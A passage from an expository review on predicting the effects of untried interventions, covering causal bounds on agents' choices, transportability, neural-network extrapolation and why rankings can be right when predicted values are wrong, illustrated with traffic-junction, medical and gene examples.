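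The disagreement can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives an example in which an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common hidden types. A patient's type determines their blood pressure Z, which is 0 or 1. The type, Z and the treatment together determine the outcome Y, which is 1 if good and 0 if bad. The system has exact information about how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. Then patients start taking a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone.

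The table shows two causal models, M and N, that both fit everything known about ordinary patients. Each pair lists the outcome under treatment 0, then the outcome under treatment 1.

| Type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes | Z set to 1, model M | Z set to 1, model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
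| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In model M with Z set to 1, treatment 0 works only for type 4, which gives 1/5 = 0.2. Treatment 1 works for types 1, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 4/5 = 0.8. In model N, treatment 0 works for types 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 0.8, and treatment 1 works only for types 1 and 4, which gives 0.4. The best treatment is therefore 1 in model M and 0 in model N.

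The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but different predictions for types 2, 3 and 5, which nobody has observed with Z = 1. Even a perfect randomised trial of the two treatments could not distinguish between the models, because it would set the treatment but not Z.

An ordinary outcome model would base its predictions on the patients who already have Z = 1. Among them, treatment 0 works half the time and treatment 1 always works, so the model would predict success rates of 0.5 and 1.0. Neither causal model gives these numbers. The resulting ranking is right under model M but wrong under model N.

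### Bounds instead of a single answer

The records still rule out some answers. Setting Z to 1 changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already have Z = 1, so their outcomes are known. The other 60% could all do badly or all do well. With treatment 0, the patients with known outcomes contribute 0.2 to the average (type 4), so the average outcome lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. With treatment 1, they contribute 0.4, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges are *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data and assumptions allow.

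The bounds on an intervention's average outcome can be too wide to rank it against doing nothing. Patients on treatment 1 average 0.6. Giving them the second drug as well could lower this to 0.4 or raise it to 1.0, so the records don't show whether the drug would help.

Bellot and colleagues use such bounds to ask what an agent will *choose* after an intervention. They assume that the agent picks the decision with the best expected outcome according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it gives the correct effects of each decision in the training environment. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour and the results does not know which grounded model the agent has. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

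Their Theorem 1 covers interventions that set some variables to fixed values z, in a situation with known details c. With outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest possible values of decision d are

L<sub>d</sub> = E<sub>d</sub>[Y | c, z] P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) / (P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>d</sub>(z)),

H<sub>d</sub> = (E<sub>d</sub>[Y | c, z] P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>d</sub>(z)) / (P<sub>d</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>d</sub>(z)),

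where the subscript d marks averages and probabilities in the training environment under that decision. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, d and d\*, with

L<sub>d</sub> − H<sub>d\*</sub> > 0.

An observer can rule out d\* only if some other decision's worst case is better than d\*'s best case. Strong predictability requires one decision whose worst case is better than the best case of every other decision.

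The medical example has no further details c, and both denominators equal 1. The worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The worst case for treatment 0 minus the best case for treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The width of the bounds explains why rare conditions leave the agent's choice open. Without further details, H<sub>d</sub> − L<sub>d</sub> = 1 − P<sub>d</sub>(z), the share of training cases in which the condition did not occur. Suppose the decision doesn't affect how often z occurs, and one decision did better than the other by g on average when it did. The theorem then rules out the worse decision only if

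P(z) > 1 / (1 + g).

In the medical example, g is 0.5, so Z = 1 would have to occur in more than two-thirds of training cases, but it occurs in only 40%. Even with the largest possible advantage, g = 1, it would have to occur in more than half. If Z = 1 never occurred, the bounds would run from 0 to 1, and the records would provide no information about the intervention's effect.

### A predicted choice is not a predicted return

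OBOE predicts agents' returns, but the theorem is about their decisions, and an observer may know one without knowing the other. Suppose Z = 1 in 70% of training cases, and in those cases treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does. The average outcome is then between 0.7 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0 and 0.3 for treatment 0. The agent will choose treatment 1, but the observer can't tell where in the first range the average outcome will fall. Conversely, if two decisions are sure to give the same return, the observer knows the return even without knowing which decision the agent will make.

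The agent can also be wrong about the modified environment. If its internal model is N but the world works like M, it chooses treatment 0. Its model predicts 0.8 for that treatment, but the patients average 0.2. To predict the return, an analyst has to predict both the agent's behaviour and the world's response correctly.

### What narrows or widens the bounds

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds, sometimes to a single number. If nothing hidden influenced both blood pressure and the outcome, the right predictions would be the averages among patients who already have Z = 1, which are 0.5 and 1.0. That assumption would rule out both M and N, since each contains such a hidden influence. Bellot and colleagues also show that a weaker assumption, which allows hidden influences only in certain places, gives narrower bounds than the data alone. Experiments on some of the variables that the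 intervention will change can also narrow the bounds, as can assumptions about the shape of the relationship.

The bounds widen if the agent's model is only roughly right. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the model to differ slightly from the training data, the two worst-case differences fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows that the mechanism behind blood pressure will change but not how, the worst-case difference between any two decisions is −1, and no data from the training environment can improve it.

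These results assume enough data to know the training distribution exactly, and a system without feedback loops. An analyst with a few hundred records would have to add sampling error to the bounds.

### Using what is known from elsewhere

A council might have no roundabouts of its own but could study those in a neighbouring town. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect *transportable* if experiments in one population, together with observations in another, determine the effect in the other. They use the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is to reweight the results by New York's ages:

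P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where z is age and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If half of the patients in Los Angeles are older, the overall rate there is 45%. If 80% are older in New York, the rate will be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

Now suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded language skills, which correlate with age and have no effect on the treatment. The cities differ in average skill. If this is only because New Yorkers acquire the skills at a younger age, and both cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies without reweighting. If it reflects a difference in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in the two cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why the populations differ.

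Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a *selection diagram*, a graph of causes and effects with a marker at every mechanism that may differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. Rules for manipulating the graph show whether the effect is transportable and, if so, which formula to use.

In the roundabout example, the council can correct for a difference in traffic volume between the towns by reweighting the neighbour's delays by its own volumes. A difference in how drivers use roundabouts is harder to correct for. The neighbour's drivers have years of practice, while the council's have none, so the marker belongs on the mechanism that turns traffic into delay. The council can't tell from the neighbour's data how large that difference is.

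### Are the worst cases realistic?

One objection to the bounds is that they allow for every model compatible with the data, however contrived. Model N requires the second drug to make treatment 0 work for two types of patient who previously did badly on it, and to stop treatment 1 working for one of them, which a doctor might reasonably consider unlikely. Hidden factors may also matter little in practice. OBOE's networks chose well when moving players, even though the recordings left out the players' memories. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring how probable each model is may be a limitation of their bounds, and they point to work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that weights models by their probability given the data.

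Weighting the models is reasonable, but the weights for models like M and N cannot come from the records. Both models fit the records equally well, so an analyst who starts out thinking M nine times as likely as N should still think so after seeing records from a million more patients. The ranking then depends on the analyst's initial judgement, which may be sound but has to be justified separately.

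Standard training can also produce models that fit the records perfectly but fail under intervention, even when nobody designs them to fail. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the ink's hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones.

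The same study proves a limit on any method that learns from observation alone. If two models fit the data but differ on a fraction D of the possible interventions, any set of predictions must be wrong about at least a fraction D/2 of all the interventions under one of the two models. For example, if the models differ on 40% of interventions, a learner can't guarantee an error rate below 20%, no matter how much observational data it has.

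Experiments can distinguish between models that observation alone cannot. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method repeatedly tries an intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, then discards the models that were wrong. In the digit task, it took an average of 13.6 edits per image before the remaining models' predictions matched, within a tolerance, for all permitted edits. Those predictions are guaranteed to be correct only if the true model was among the original candidates. A council that can run only one trial might similarly choose a layout for which its plausible traffic models predict different results, even if it doesn't expect to build that layout.

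## What allows a model to predict beyond the options it has seen?

Any set of records fits infinitely many functions, and their predictions can differ by any amount for options the records don't cover. Suppose the delay at a junction depends on x, its traffic in thousands of vehicles an hour, and the records cover x from 1 to 2. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher et al., 2026) compares two formulas that would fit such records about equally well, x² and 4<sup>x−1</sup>. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they never differ by more than 0.27 in between. At x = 3, they give 9 and 16. A layout with a known delay of 12 would therefore rank below this junction under the first formula and above it under the second.

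Noisy records may not even distinguish between two given formulas. Suppose the formulas typically differ by ε inside the range, and there are n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can identify the right formula with a probability above

Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

in both cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, this limit is Φ(0.5), or 69%. More measurements raise it, but there are always other formulas that agree more closely inside the range.

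Choosing among the formulas therefore requires an assumption, which can enter through a choice that looks purely technical, such as which inputs the network receives. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict sin(x) between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs build in the assumption that the pattern repeats. If the data had come from a polynomial that closely matches the sine curve only inside the training range, the second network's error outside that range would have been about 100%.

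### Effects that add up in a hidden space

One useful assumption is that the effects of different treatments add up. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, apply it to experiments that switch off genes in cells. They describe each treatment by a vector **a** with one entry per gene, which is 1 if the treatment switches that gene off and 0 if not. A cell has a hidden state z, which the treatment shifts, and the measurements x depend on the shifted state:

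z = z<sub>base</sub> + W**a**, x = f(z).

Each column of the matrix W is the shift in the hidden state from one gene. These shifts add up, but the measured effects may not, because f can be nonlinear.

Let **a**<sub>0</sub> be a reference treatment, such as leaving the cells alone, and let **a**<sub>1</sub>, …, **a**<sub>M</sub> be the other tested treatments. The *span* of the tested treatments is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding the differences **a**<sub>e</sub> − **a**<sub>0</sub>. The *span theorem* covers any new treatment whose own difference from **a**<sub>0</sub> lies in this set:

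**a**<sub>new</sub> − **a**<sub>0</sub> = Σ<sub>e</sub> c<sub>e</sub>(**a**<sub>e</sub> − **a**<sub>0</sub>).

For such a treatment, the training data determine the whole distribution of measurements. The theorem requires f to be smooth and invertible, the hidden state to be normally distributed across cells, and the analyst to know how many dimensions the hidden state has. Together, the tested treatments must also shift the hidden state in every direction.

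Suppose a laboratory has tested no treatment (0,0,0), gene 1 alone (1,0,0) and gene 2 alone (0,1,0). The table is for a cell whose hidden state starts at zero. It uses the shifts and the function f(z) = e<sup>z₁</sup>(cos z₂, sin z₂) from a simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues.

| Treatment | Hidden state | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None, (0,0,0) | (0, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Gene 1, (1,0,0) | (1, 0) | (2.72, 0.00) |
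| Gene 2, (0,1,0) | (0, 1) | (0.54, 0.84) |
| Both, (1,1,0) | (1, 1) | (1.47, 2.29) |

The treatment (1,1,0) is inside the span because it is the sum of two tested treatments. A model that has learned the hidden space can add the two shifts in that space and predict (1.47, 2.29). Adding the measured changes directly would give (2.26, 0.84), which is far off.

The treatment (0,0,1) is outside the span of the tested vectors, because every combination of them has zero as its third entry. Gene 3 might shift the hidden state by (1, 1), as genes 1 and 2 do together, but the data contain no evidence of this.

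Prior knowledge can make it possible to predict gene 3's effect from tests of genes 1 and 2. Suppose biologists describe the three genes by the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2). The third vector equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so if the genes' shifts to the hidden state combine in the same way, gene 3 shifts it by (1, 0.2). This prediction is only as good as the descriptions. If gene 3's true shift is (1, 1), the prediction will be wrong, and the tests of genes 1 and 2 will not reveal the error.

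If a town has records only from periods when it changed nothing, the span contains only the do-nothing option. If the council has tried retimed lights and a turning lane separately, the theorem could cover using both together, but not building a roundabout. Even the prediction for the combination could be wrong if the two interact, for example if a turning lane helps only when the lights include a turning phase. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open how to model interactions without losing the ability to extrapolate.

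Being inside the span may not be enough in practice either. In their simulation, the training data included switching off gene 3 alone, which shifted the hidden state by (1, 1). Switching off genes 1 and 3 together was then inside the span, but it moved the hidden state to around (2, 1), where there was little training data. Their method predicted the hidden state correctly, up to a change of coordinates, but the network that turned hidden states into measurements was inaccurate in that region. On real gene data, the method did only about as well as a linear model.

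*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) uses a related idea, that a model can handle a new task if the task equals a known one plus a change that occurred in training. A model trained on junctions that went from one lane to two might predict the effect of a third lane by applying the same change to a two-lane junction. This works only if the third lane has the same kind of effect as the second.

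### Unfamiliar actions with familiar consequences

An action can be outside the tested range while the conditions it creates are not. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, use this to predict the effects of untried actions. In their set-up,

Z = MA + V, X = g(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

The action A shifts a hidden cause Z linearly, and V is the variation in Z from other sources. The analyst sees the outcome Y and a variable X, which may be a complicated function of Z.

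In a traffic version, A could be the change in the length of a green light, Z the queue, X the images from a camera and Y the delay. Suppose the council has varied the green light at random by up to 5 seconds, and each second less adds 2 vehicles to the queue on average. Cutting 10 seconds would add 20 vehicles. Nobody has tried this, but queues that long may already form on busy days, so the records show how much delay they cause. The expected outcome of an untried action a\* is

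E[Y | do(A = a\*)] = E[ℓ(Ma\* + V)],

which requires only M, the distribution of V, and the function ℓ at values of Z that the records contain.

The records for busy days can mislead, because U may depend on V. Rain, for instance, could lengthen queues and also make drivers slower to pull away. The method deals with this in two steps:

1. **Learn the hidden cause.** An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns a short description of X. A penalty makes the average description change in a straight line with the action. Under the paper's assumptions, this recovers Z up to shifting, stretching and rotating, which is enough for the next step.
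2. **Separate the other influences.** Subtracting the part of the description that the action explains leaves an estimate of V. A second model then predicts Y as a function of Z plus a function of V. The V part absorbs the effect of the rain, so the Z part shows what the queue itself does.

Fitting the outcome directly to the action is not enough to predict outcomes outside the tested range, even with unlimited data. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two systems of this form can have the same average outcome for every action in that range and different averages outside it.

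They compared the two approaches in a simulation with 10,000 observations and a wavy relation between cause and outcome, ℓ(z) = −2z + 10 sin z. The training actions lay between −γ and γ, with γ set to 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2. An ordinary network that predicted the outcome from the action failed beyond the training range for all three values of γ. The structured method improved as the range widened, and its predictions were nearly perfect at γ = 1.2. In further tests with 2, 4 and 10 actions at once, training values ran from −1 to 1 and test values from −3 to −1. The structured method had much lower errors than the ordinary network and did about as well as a version that was given Z directly.

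These simulations satisfied the method's assumptions by design. But at a real junction, queues can grow much faster than linearly once more vehicles arrive than the lights can clear. V must also vary widely enough to produce the conditions that the new action would create, and the action must affect the outcome only through Z. A roundabout does not fit this framework because no length of green light corresponds to one.

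### How networks continue past their data

Every network has some built-in assumption about what lies beyond its data, even if nobody chose it. The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the network's predictions form straight pieces joined at corners. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of such networks become nearly straight lines almost immediately outside the training range. They also proved this for very wide two-layer networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that there are no data outside that range to create new corners, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely.

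For example, a ReLU network can fit x² closely between −3 and 3. If it continues past 3 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, it will predict 51 for x = 10, where the true value is 100. More data between −3 and 3 would improve the fit there but not at 10.

Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true relation is linear, but the network needs training data in every direction from the origin to learn that relation. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input never varied in training, or when inputs took only negative values. Missing combinations of inputs can cause the same problem. If every busy junction in the town's records has traffic lights, the network has no data in the direction of "busy, without lights".

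Other networks' predictions level off instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input. This would give all distant candidates similar scores, so small errors would decide their order. Straight-line extrapolation would instead favour the most extreme candidates in whichever direction looked good in the records.

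*Into the danger zone* (2026) points out that networks for scientific problems often predict well much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. Success depends on matching the network to the problem. Aguilar and colleagues illustrated this by using 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the distance and the star's mass. Linear regression on these logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A flexible network's error was 79% with the raw numbers and still 61% with the logarithms, because it did not continue the straight line.

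### Models built from objects and relations

A graph neural network treats a scene as objects with links between them and applies the same learned rule to every link, so it can accept arrangements of any size. Xu and colleagues use shortest paths to explain why such a network can sometimes extrapolate. The shortest distance to a place is the smallest total, among its neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the last step. If the network has the minimum operation built in, it only has to learn addition, which is linear. Networks built this way worked on graphs of unfamiliar sizes and structures, while networks that summed over neighbours did not. Building in the right operation made less difference within the training range, so its value would not have been clear from accuracy within that range.

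*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that even complete data on some arrangements of objects and relations do not determine what happens in new arrangements without further assumptions. In its example, a car obeys pedestrian signals. Under one rule, the car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk". Under another, it brakes if an odd number of them do. Under either rule, the driver does the opposite 20% of the time. The rules are equivalent when a car has only one signal. But when a car has two signals, both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, it brakes 80% of the time under the first rule and 20% under the second. Adding the second signal therefore looks fairly safe under the first rule and dangerous under the second.

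Ejaz and Bareinboim show how assumptions about which attributes affect which others can settle some of these questions. Their networks outperformed non-relational ones on simulated traffic scenes. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* that certain object-based autoencoders can handle new combinations, given assumptions about their structure.

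Object-based models do not always have an advantage in practice. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and held out 20% of the possible combinations of properties such as shape, size and material. In one comparison with a small question-answering model and moderately varied training images, object-based descriptions raised accuracy on the held-out combinations from 59% to 71%. With a larger model and more varied images, ordinary descriptions reached 85% and object-based ones 83%. Even a model that received the true properties of every object did worse on new combinations when it had trained on fewer combinations.

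This may be relevant to OBOE's results, where the graph-based RFM was the best network for adding walls but still fell far short of the benchmark.

### Theories of behaviour

A theory of how people choose can link a new option to familiar ones. For example, if drivers pull out whenever the gap in traffic exceeds five seconds, an analyst could estimate that threshold at ordinary junctions and use it to predict delays at a roundabout. The prediction would be wrong if drivers accepted shorter gaps at the roundabout.

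The lottery study by Andrews and colleagues tested this kind of transfer. Within a group, the flexible methods were only slightly more accurate than the economic theories. The error of cumulative prospect theory averaged 1.06 times that of the random forest. In new groups, the economic theories were more reliable, mainly because they predicted better for unfamiliar lotteries.

A small example from their paper shows why. Suppose the training data cover only one lottery, which pays $10 or nothing with equal probability and which people value at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this value by assuming a certain level of risk aversion, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for everything. If a new group values the same lottery at $4, both predictions are off by $1. But if a different lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the theory predicts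 just under $11 while the tree still predicts $3.

The real data fit this explanation. In three groups, everyone saw the same pair of prizes, and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when they were trained on other groups.

Prospect theory's good fit within a group is not strong evidence for it, because the theory could also fit many patterns that people don't follow. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure of how much a model rules out, from 0 for one that can fit any pattern to 1 for one that fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes. Its success with new lotteries is more convincing. Liang also cites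 a 2019 study by Gechter and colleagues on cash payments to families, in which economic models gave better policy recommendations for new settings than flexible methods did.

### Forecasting the error itself

The error ranges given earlier for prospect theory and the random forest are *forecast intervals*, the ranges in which a method's error in a new group is likely to fall. To build them, Andrews and colleagues trained each method on one group, tested it on each of the other 43, and repeated this for all 44 groups. This gave 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors per method. Each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that method's errors.

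If n is the number of groups, r the number used for training and τ the upper percentile, the chance that the interval contains the error for a new group is at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1.

Here this is 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 81%. It is below 90% because the analyst has not seen the new group. All 45 groups would form 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs, and the analyst has errors for only 43/45 of them.

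The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same source as the old ones, as if all 45 were random draws from one large collection. Andrews and colleagues also give a version that relaxes this assumption. If any group can be at most Γ times more or less likely to occur as the new group than as a training group, n + Γ² replaces n + 1 in the formula. With Γ = 2, the guarantee falls to 70%, and the interval must also widen to allow for the least favourable weighting of the groups.

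Neither version applies to a council that has observed 44 undisturbed junctions and now plans a roundabout, because a junction with a roundabout does not come from the same source as those 44. Andrews and colleagues note that their method can cover new policies if the analyst has many pairs of "before" and "after" data. The council would need a collection of past junction changes, each with a prediction from the data before the change and a measured outcome after it. The planned change would also have to resemble the past ones.

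### Testing an assumption before relying on it

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random parts of the data, so it tests an assumption only within the range the data already cover. Aguilar and colleagues instead held out a strip at the edge of that range. In 300 trials with data from a sine curve, this test chose the right one of four sets of inputs every time, while cross-validation chose it 81% of the time and otherwise picked a polynomial. A council whose recorded flows reach 1,800 vehicles an hour could train its model on flows up to 1,500 and test it on the rest before using it to predict for 2,400. The test would miss any change in behaviour that begins above 1,800.

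The same idea works for the other assumptions, with different data held out:

- **Effects that add up.** Hold out treatments that were tested in combination, and predict them from the separate ones.
- **Actions that shift a hidden cause in a straight line.** Hold out the largest changes tried so far. The analyst can also check whether the conditions that the new action should create already occur in the records.
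- **Rules for objects and relations.** Hold out whole arrangements, such as every crossing with two signals, instead of random moments from all crossings.
- **A theory of behaviour.** Hold out types of choice as well as groups of people. For the gap rule, an analyst could estimate drivers' thresholds at junctions with stop signs and predict delays at priority junctions.

These tests matter because a partly correct assumption can do more harm than none. In a simulation where four repeating inputs jointly affected the outcome, Aguilar and colleagues built the repetition of only some inputs into the model. Its error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a model with no repetition built in. In another test, they gave the model a frequency that was off by 10%. Its error outside the range was about 30 times as large as with the correct frequency, even though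 its error inside the range was lower.

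## Why can the order of the options be right when the predicted values are wrong?

A model that extrapolates will often predict the wrong values, but it can still lead to the right choice. Suppose drivers slow down to read the signs at any unfamiliar type of junction, including roundabouts. The town's records contain no such junctions, so its model misses this delay and overestimates the return of every roundabout by 20 seconds. If the true returns are −30 for a full roundabout and −45 for a mini-roundabout, the model predicts −10 and −25. The difference is still 15 seconds, so the model ranks the two options correctly.

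### Errors that cancel

Let v be an option's true value and e the model's error, meaning the predicted value minus the true one. The predicted difference between options A and B is

(v<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>A</sub>) − (v<sub>B</sub> + e<sub>B</sub>) = (v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>) + (e<sub>A</sub> − e<sub>B</sub>).

Any error that A and B share cancels when their predictions are compared. If A is better, the model reverses their order only if e<sub>B</sub> exceeds e<sub>A</sub> by more than A's true lead. A model that is 20 seconds too optimistic about every layout therefore orders them perfectly. A model that is never more than 2 seconds off can reverse two layouts that are 3 seconds apart if it underestimates the better one and overestimates the other.

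The order also stays right under some errors that differ between options. A model that exaggerates every effect by the same factor, as some forecasts of survey experiments roughly do, still puts the effects in the right order. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if the predictions always rise when the true values rise, the option with the highest prediction is the best one.

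Small errors in the differences also keep the regret small. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, shows that if the predicted lead of the best option over each other option is wrong by at most ε, the regret is at most ε. The chosen option has the highest prediction, so the best option's predicted lead over it is at most zero. The best option's true lead over it, which is the regret, is therefore at most ε. If the town's model is wrong by 20 seconds about every roundabout but by only 4 seconds about the differences between them, the chosen roundabout is at most 4 seconds per driver worse than the best one.

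More of the error cancels when the options are similar. A model that leaves out the delay from unfamiliar signs makes about the same error for two roundabouts, but not for a roundabout and a retimed set of lights. It may therefore order layouts well within each type but badly across types.

### How large an error does a reversal take?

Suppose A is better than B by at least γ. If the model reverses them, its two errors must differ by at least γ, so at least one of them must be γ/2 or more in size. The chance that an error is that large is at most 4/γ² times its mean squared error (MSE), because errors of that size would otherwise push the average higher. Adding the chances for the two options gives

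P(reversal) ≤ (4/γ²)(MSE<sub>A</sub> + MSE<sub>B</sub>).

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use this bound to connect prediction error to ranking error.

For the two roundabouts, γ is 15 seconds. If the model's typical error on each is 3 seconds, both MSEs are 9, and the chance of a reversal is at most 4/225 × 18 = 0.32. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed around zero, the actual chance is only about 0.0002. For a mini-roundabout and a turning lane that are 3 seconds apart, the formula gives 8, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. With the same normal errors, the chance of a reversal is about 0.24.

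The bound also takes no account of cancellation. If the model overestimates both roundabouts by a further 20 seconds, each MSE rises to 409 and the formula gives 14.5, although the chance of a reversal has not changed. Using the error in the difference avoids this problem:

P(reversal) ≤ E[(e<sub>A</sub> − e<sub>B</sub>)²]/γ².

With independent errors of 3 seconds, this gives 18/225 = 0.08, with or without the extra 20 seconds. If an analyst reports only the average error of each prediction, readers can't calculate this figure.

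### The do-nothing option

The training data includes doing nothing, so the model's error for that option is usually small. The other candidates may all share a large error, which cancels when the analyst compares them with each other but not with doing nothing.

Suppose that at another junction the true returns are −60 for doing nothing, −65 for a mini-roundabout and −75 for a full roundabout. A model that overestimates the returns of both roundabouts by 20 seconds predicts −60, −45 and −55. It correctly ranks the mini-roundabout above the full one, but it also ranks the mini-roundabout above doing nothing, when building it would slow each driver by 5 seconds. If the model instead underestimated both returns by the same amount, it could rank a roundabout that would help below doing nothing.

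This may have happened when OBOE's networks added walls in Harvest that did worse than doing nothing. An error shared by the predictions for all new walls would explain the poor result, but so would errors specific to the walls the networks chose.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show that a system's effect can depend heavily on whether it can let the agent decide for itself. They trained a controller to choose whether a language-model agent's next action should be asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The controller did not score the option of leaving the choice to the agent. When it stayed active throughout each task, it intervened at 93% of decision points, and the agent's benchmark score fell by 0.071. When a rule returned control to the agent after the controller had made the same choice three times in a row, the controller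 intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034.

Besides the missing option, repeated interventions may have contributed to the fall, because the controller had been trained on single interventions after which the agent carried on alone. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing well, because the tests could not distinguish the controller's performance from that of a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

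### A nearly perfect order with the wrong winner

Spearman correlation gives the top place no special weight. Suppose a model orders every candidate correctly except the best one, which it ranks kth. The best candidate is then k − 1 places too low, and k − 1 others are each one place too high, so the squared rank differences add up to (k − 1)² + (k − 1) = k(k − 1). The table shows the resulting correlations.

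| Predicted place of the best candidate | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 36 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With 36 candidates, as when OBOE moved players, a model could rank the best candidate tenth and still have a correlation of 0.99. This could realistically happen because the best candidate may be the one least like anything in the records.

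A model can even predict the values of almost all options accurately and still lack the information needed to find a good one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review several proofs of this by Balkanski and colleagues. One concerns maximum coverage, such as choosing a fixed number of bus stops to put as many homes as possible within reach. A planner who can calculate the coverage of any set of stops can always reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage with a simple step-by-step method. With only a reasonable number of recorded examples, the planner can still learn to predict the coverage of most sets accurately, but no method guarantees any fixed share of the best coverage. The examples may not reveal the few details that the best sets depend on.

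Qian and colleagues show that it is enough for a model to be accurate on the options the search method examines. For a short list of layouts, those options are all the layouts on the list, including the strangest.

### A bound with a term for unfamiliar designs

Lyu and colleagues study *offline model-based optimisation*, in which researchers use a fixed set of past designs, such as materials or DNA sequences, and their measured scores to look for a better design without running more tests. Unlike OBOE's recordings, such data already contain many different options, but the best designs may be unlike any of them.

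A design is near-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible. The *ranking error* is the probability that the model fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. For a model trained on pairs of designs, Lyu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ranking error ≤ Ê + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m) + Δ.

Here, Ê is the share of training pairs that the model misorders, R measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, and m is the number of past designs. The last term, Δ, is the effect of distribution shift. It is the largest gap that any model of this type has between its error rates on the pairs that matter and on the training pairs.

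With δ = 0.05, the third term is 0.037 for 10,000 designs and 0.0037 for a million. But more data of the same kind does not reduce Δ, and researchers can't calculate Δ without knowing how the near-optimal designs compare with the rest.

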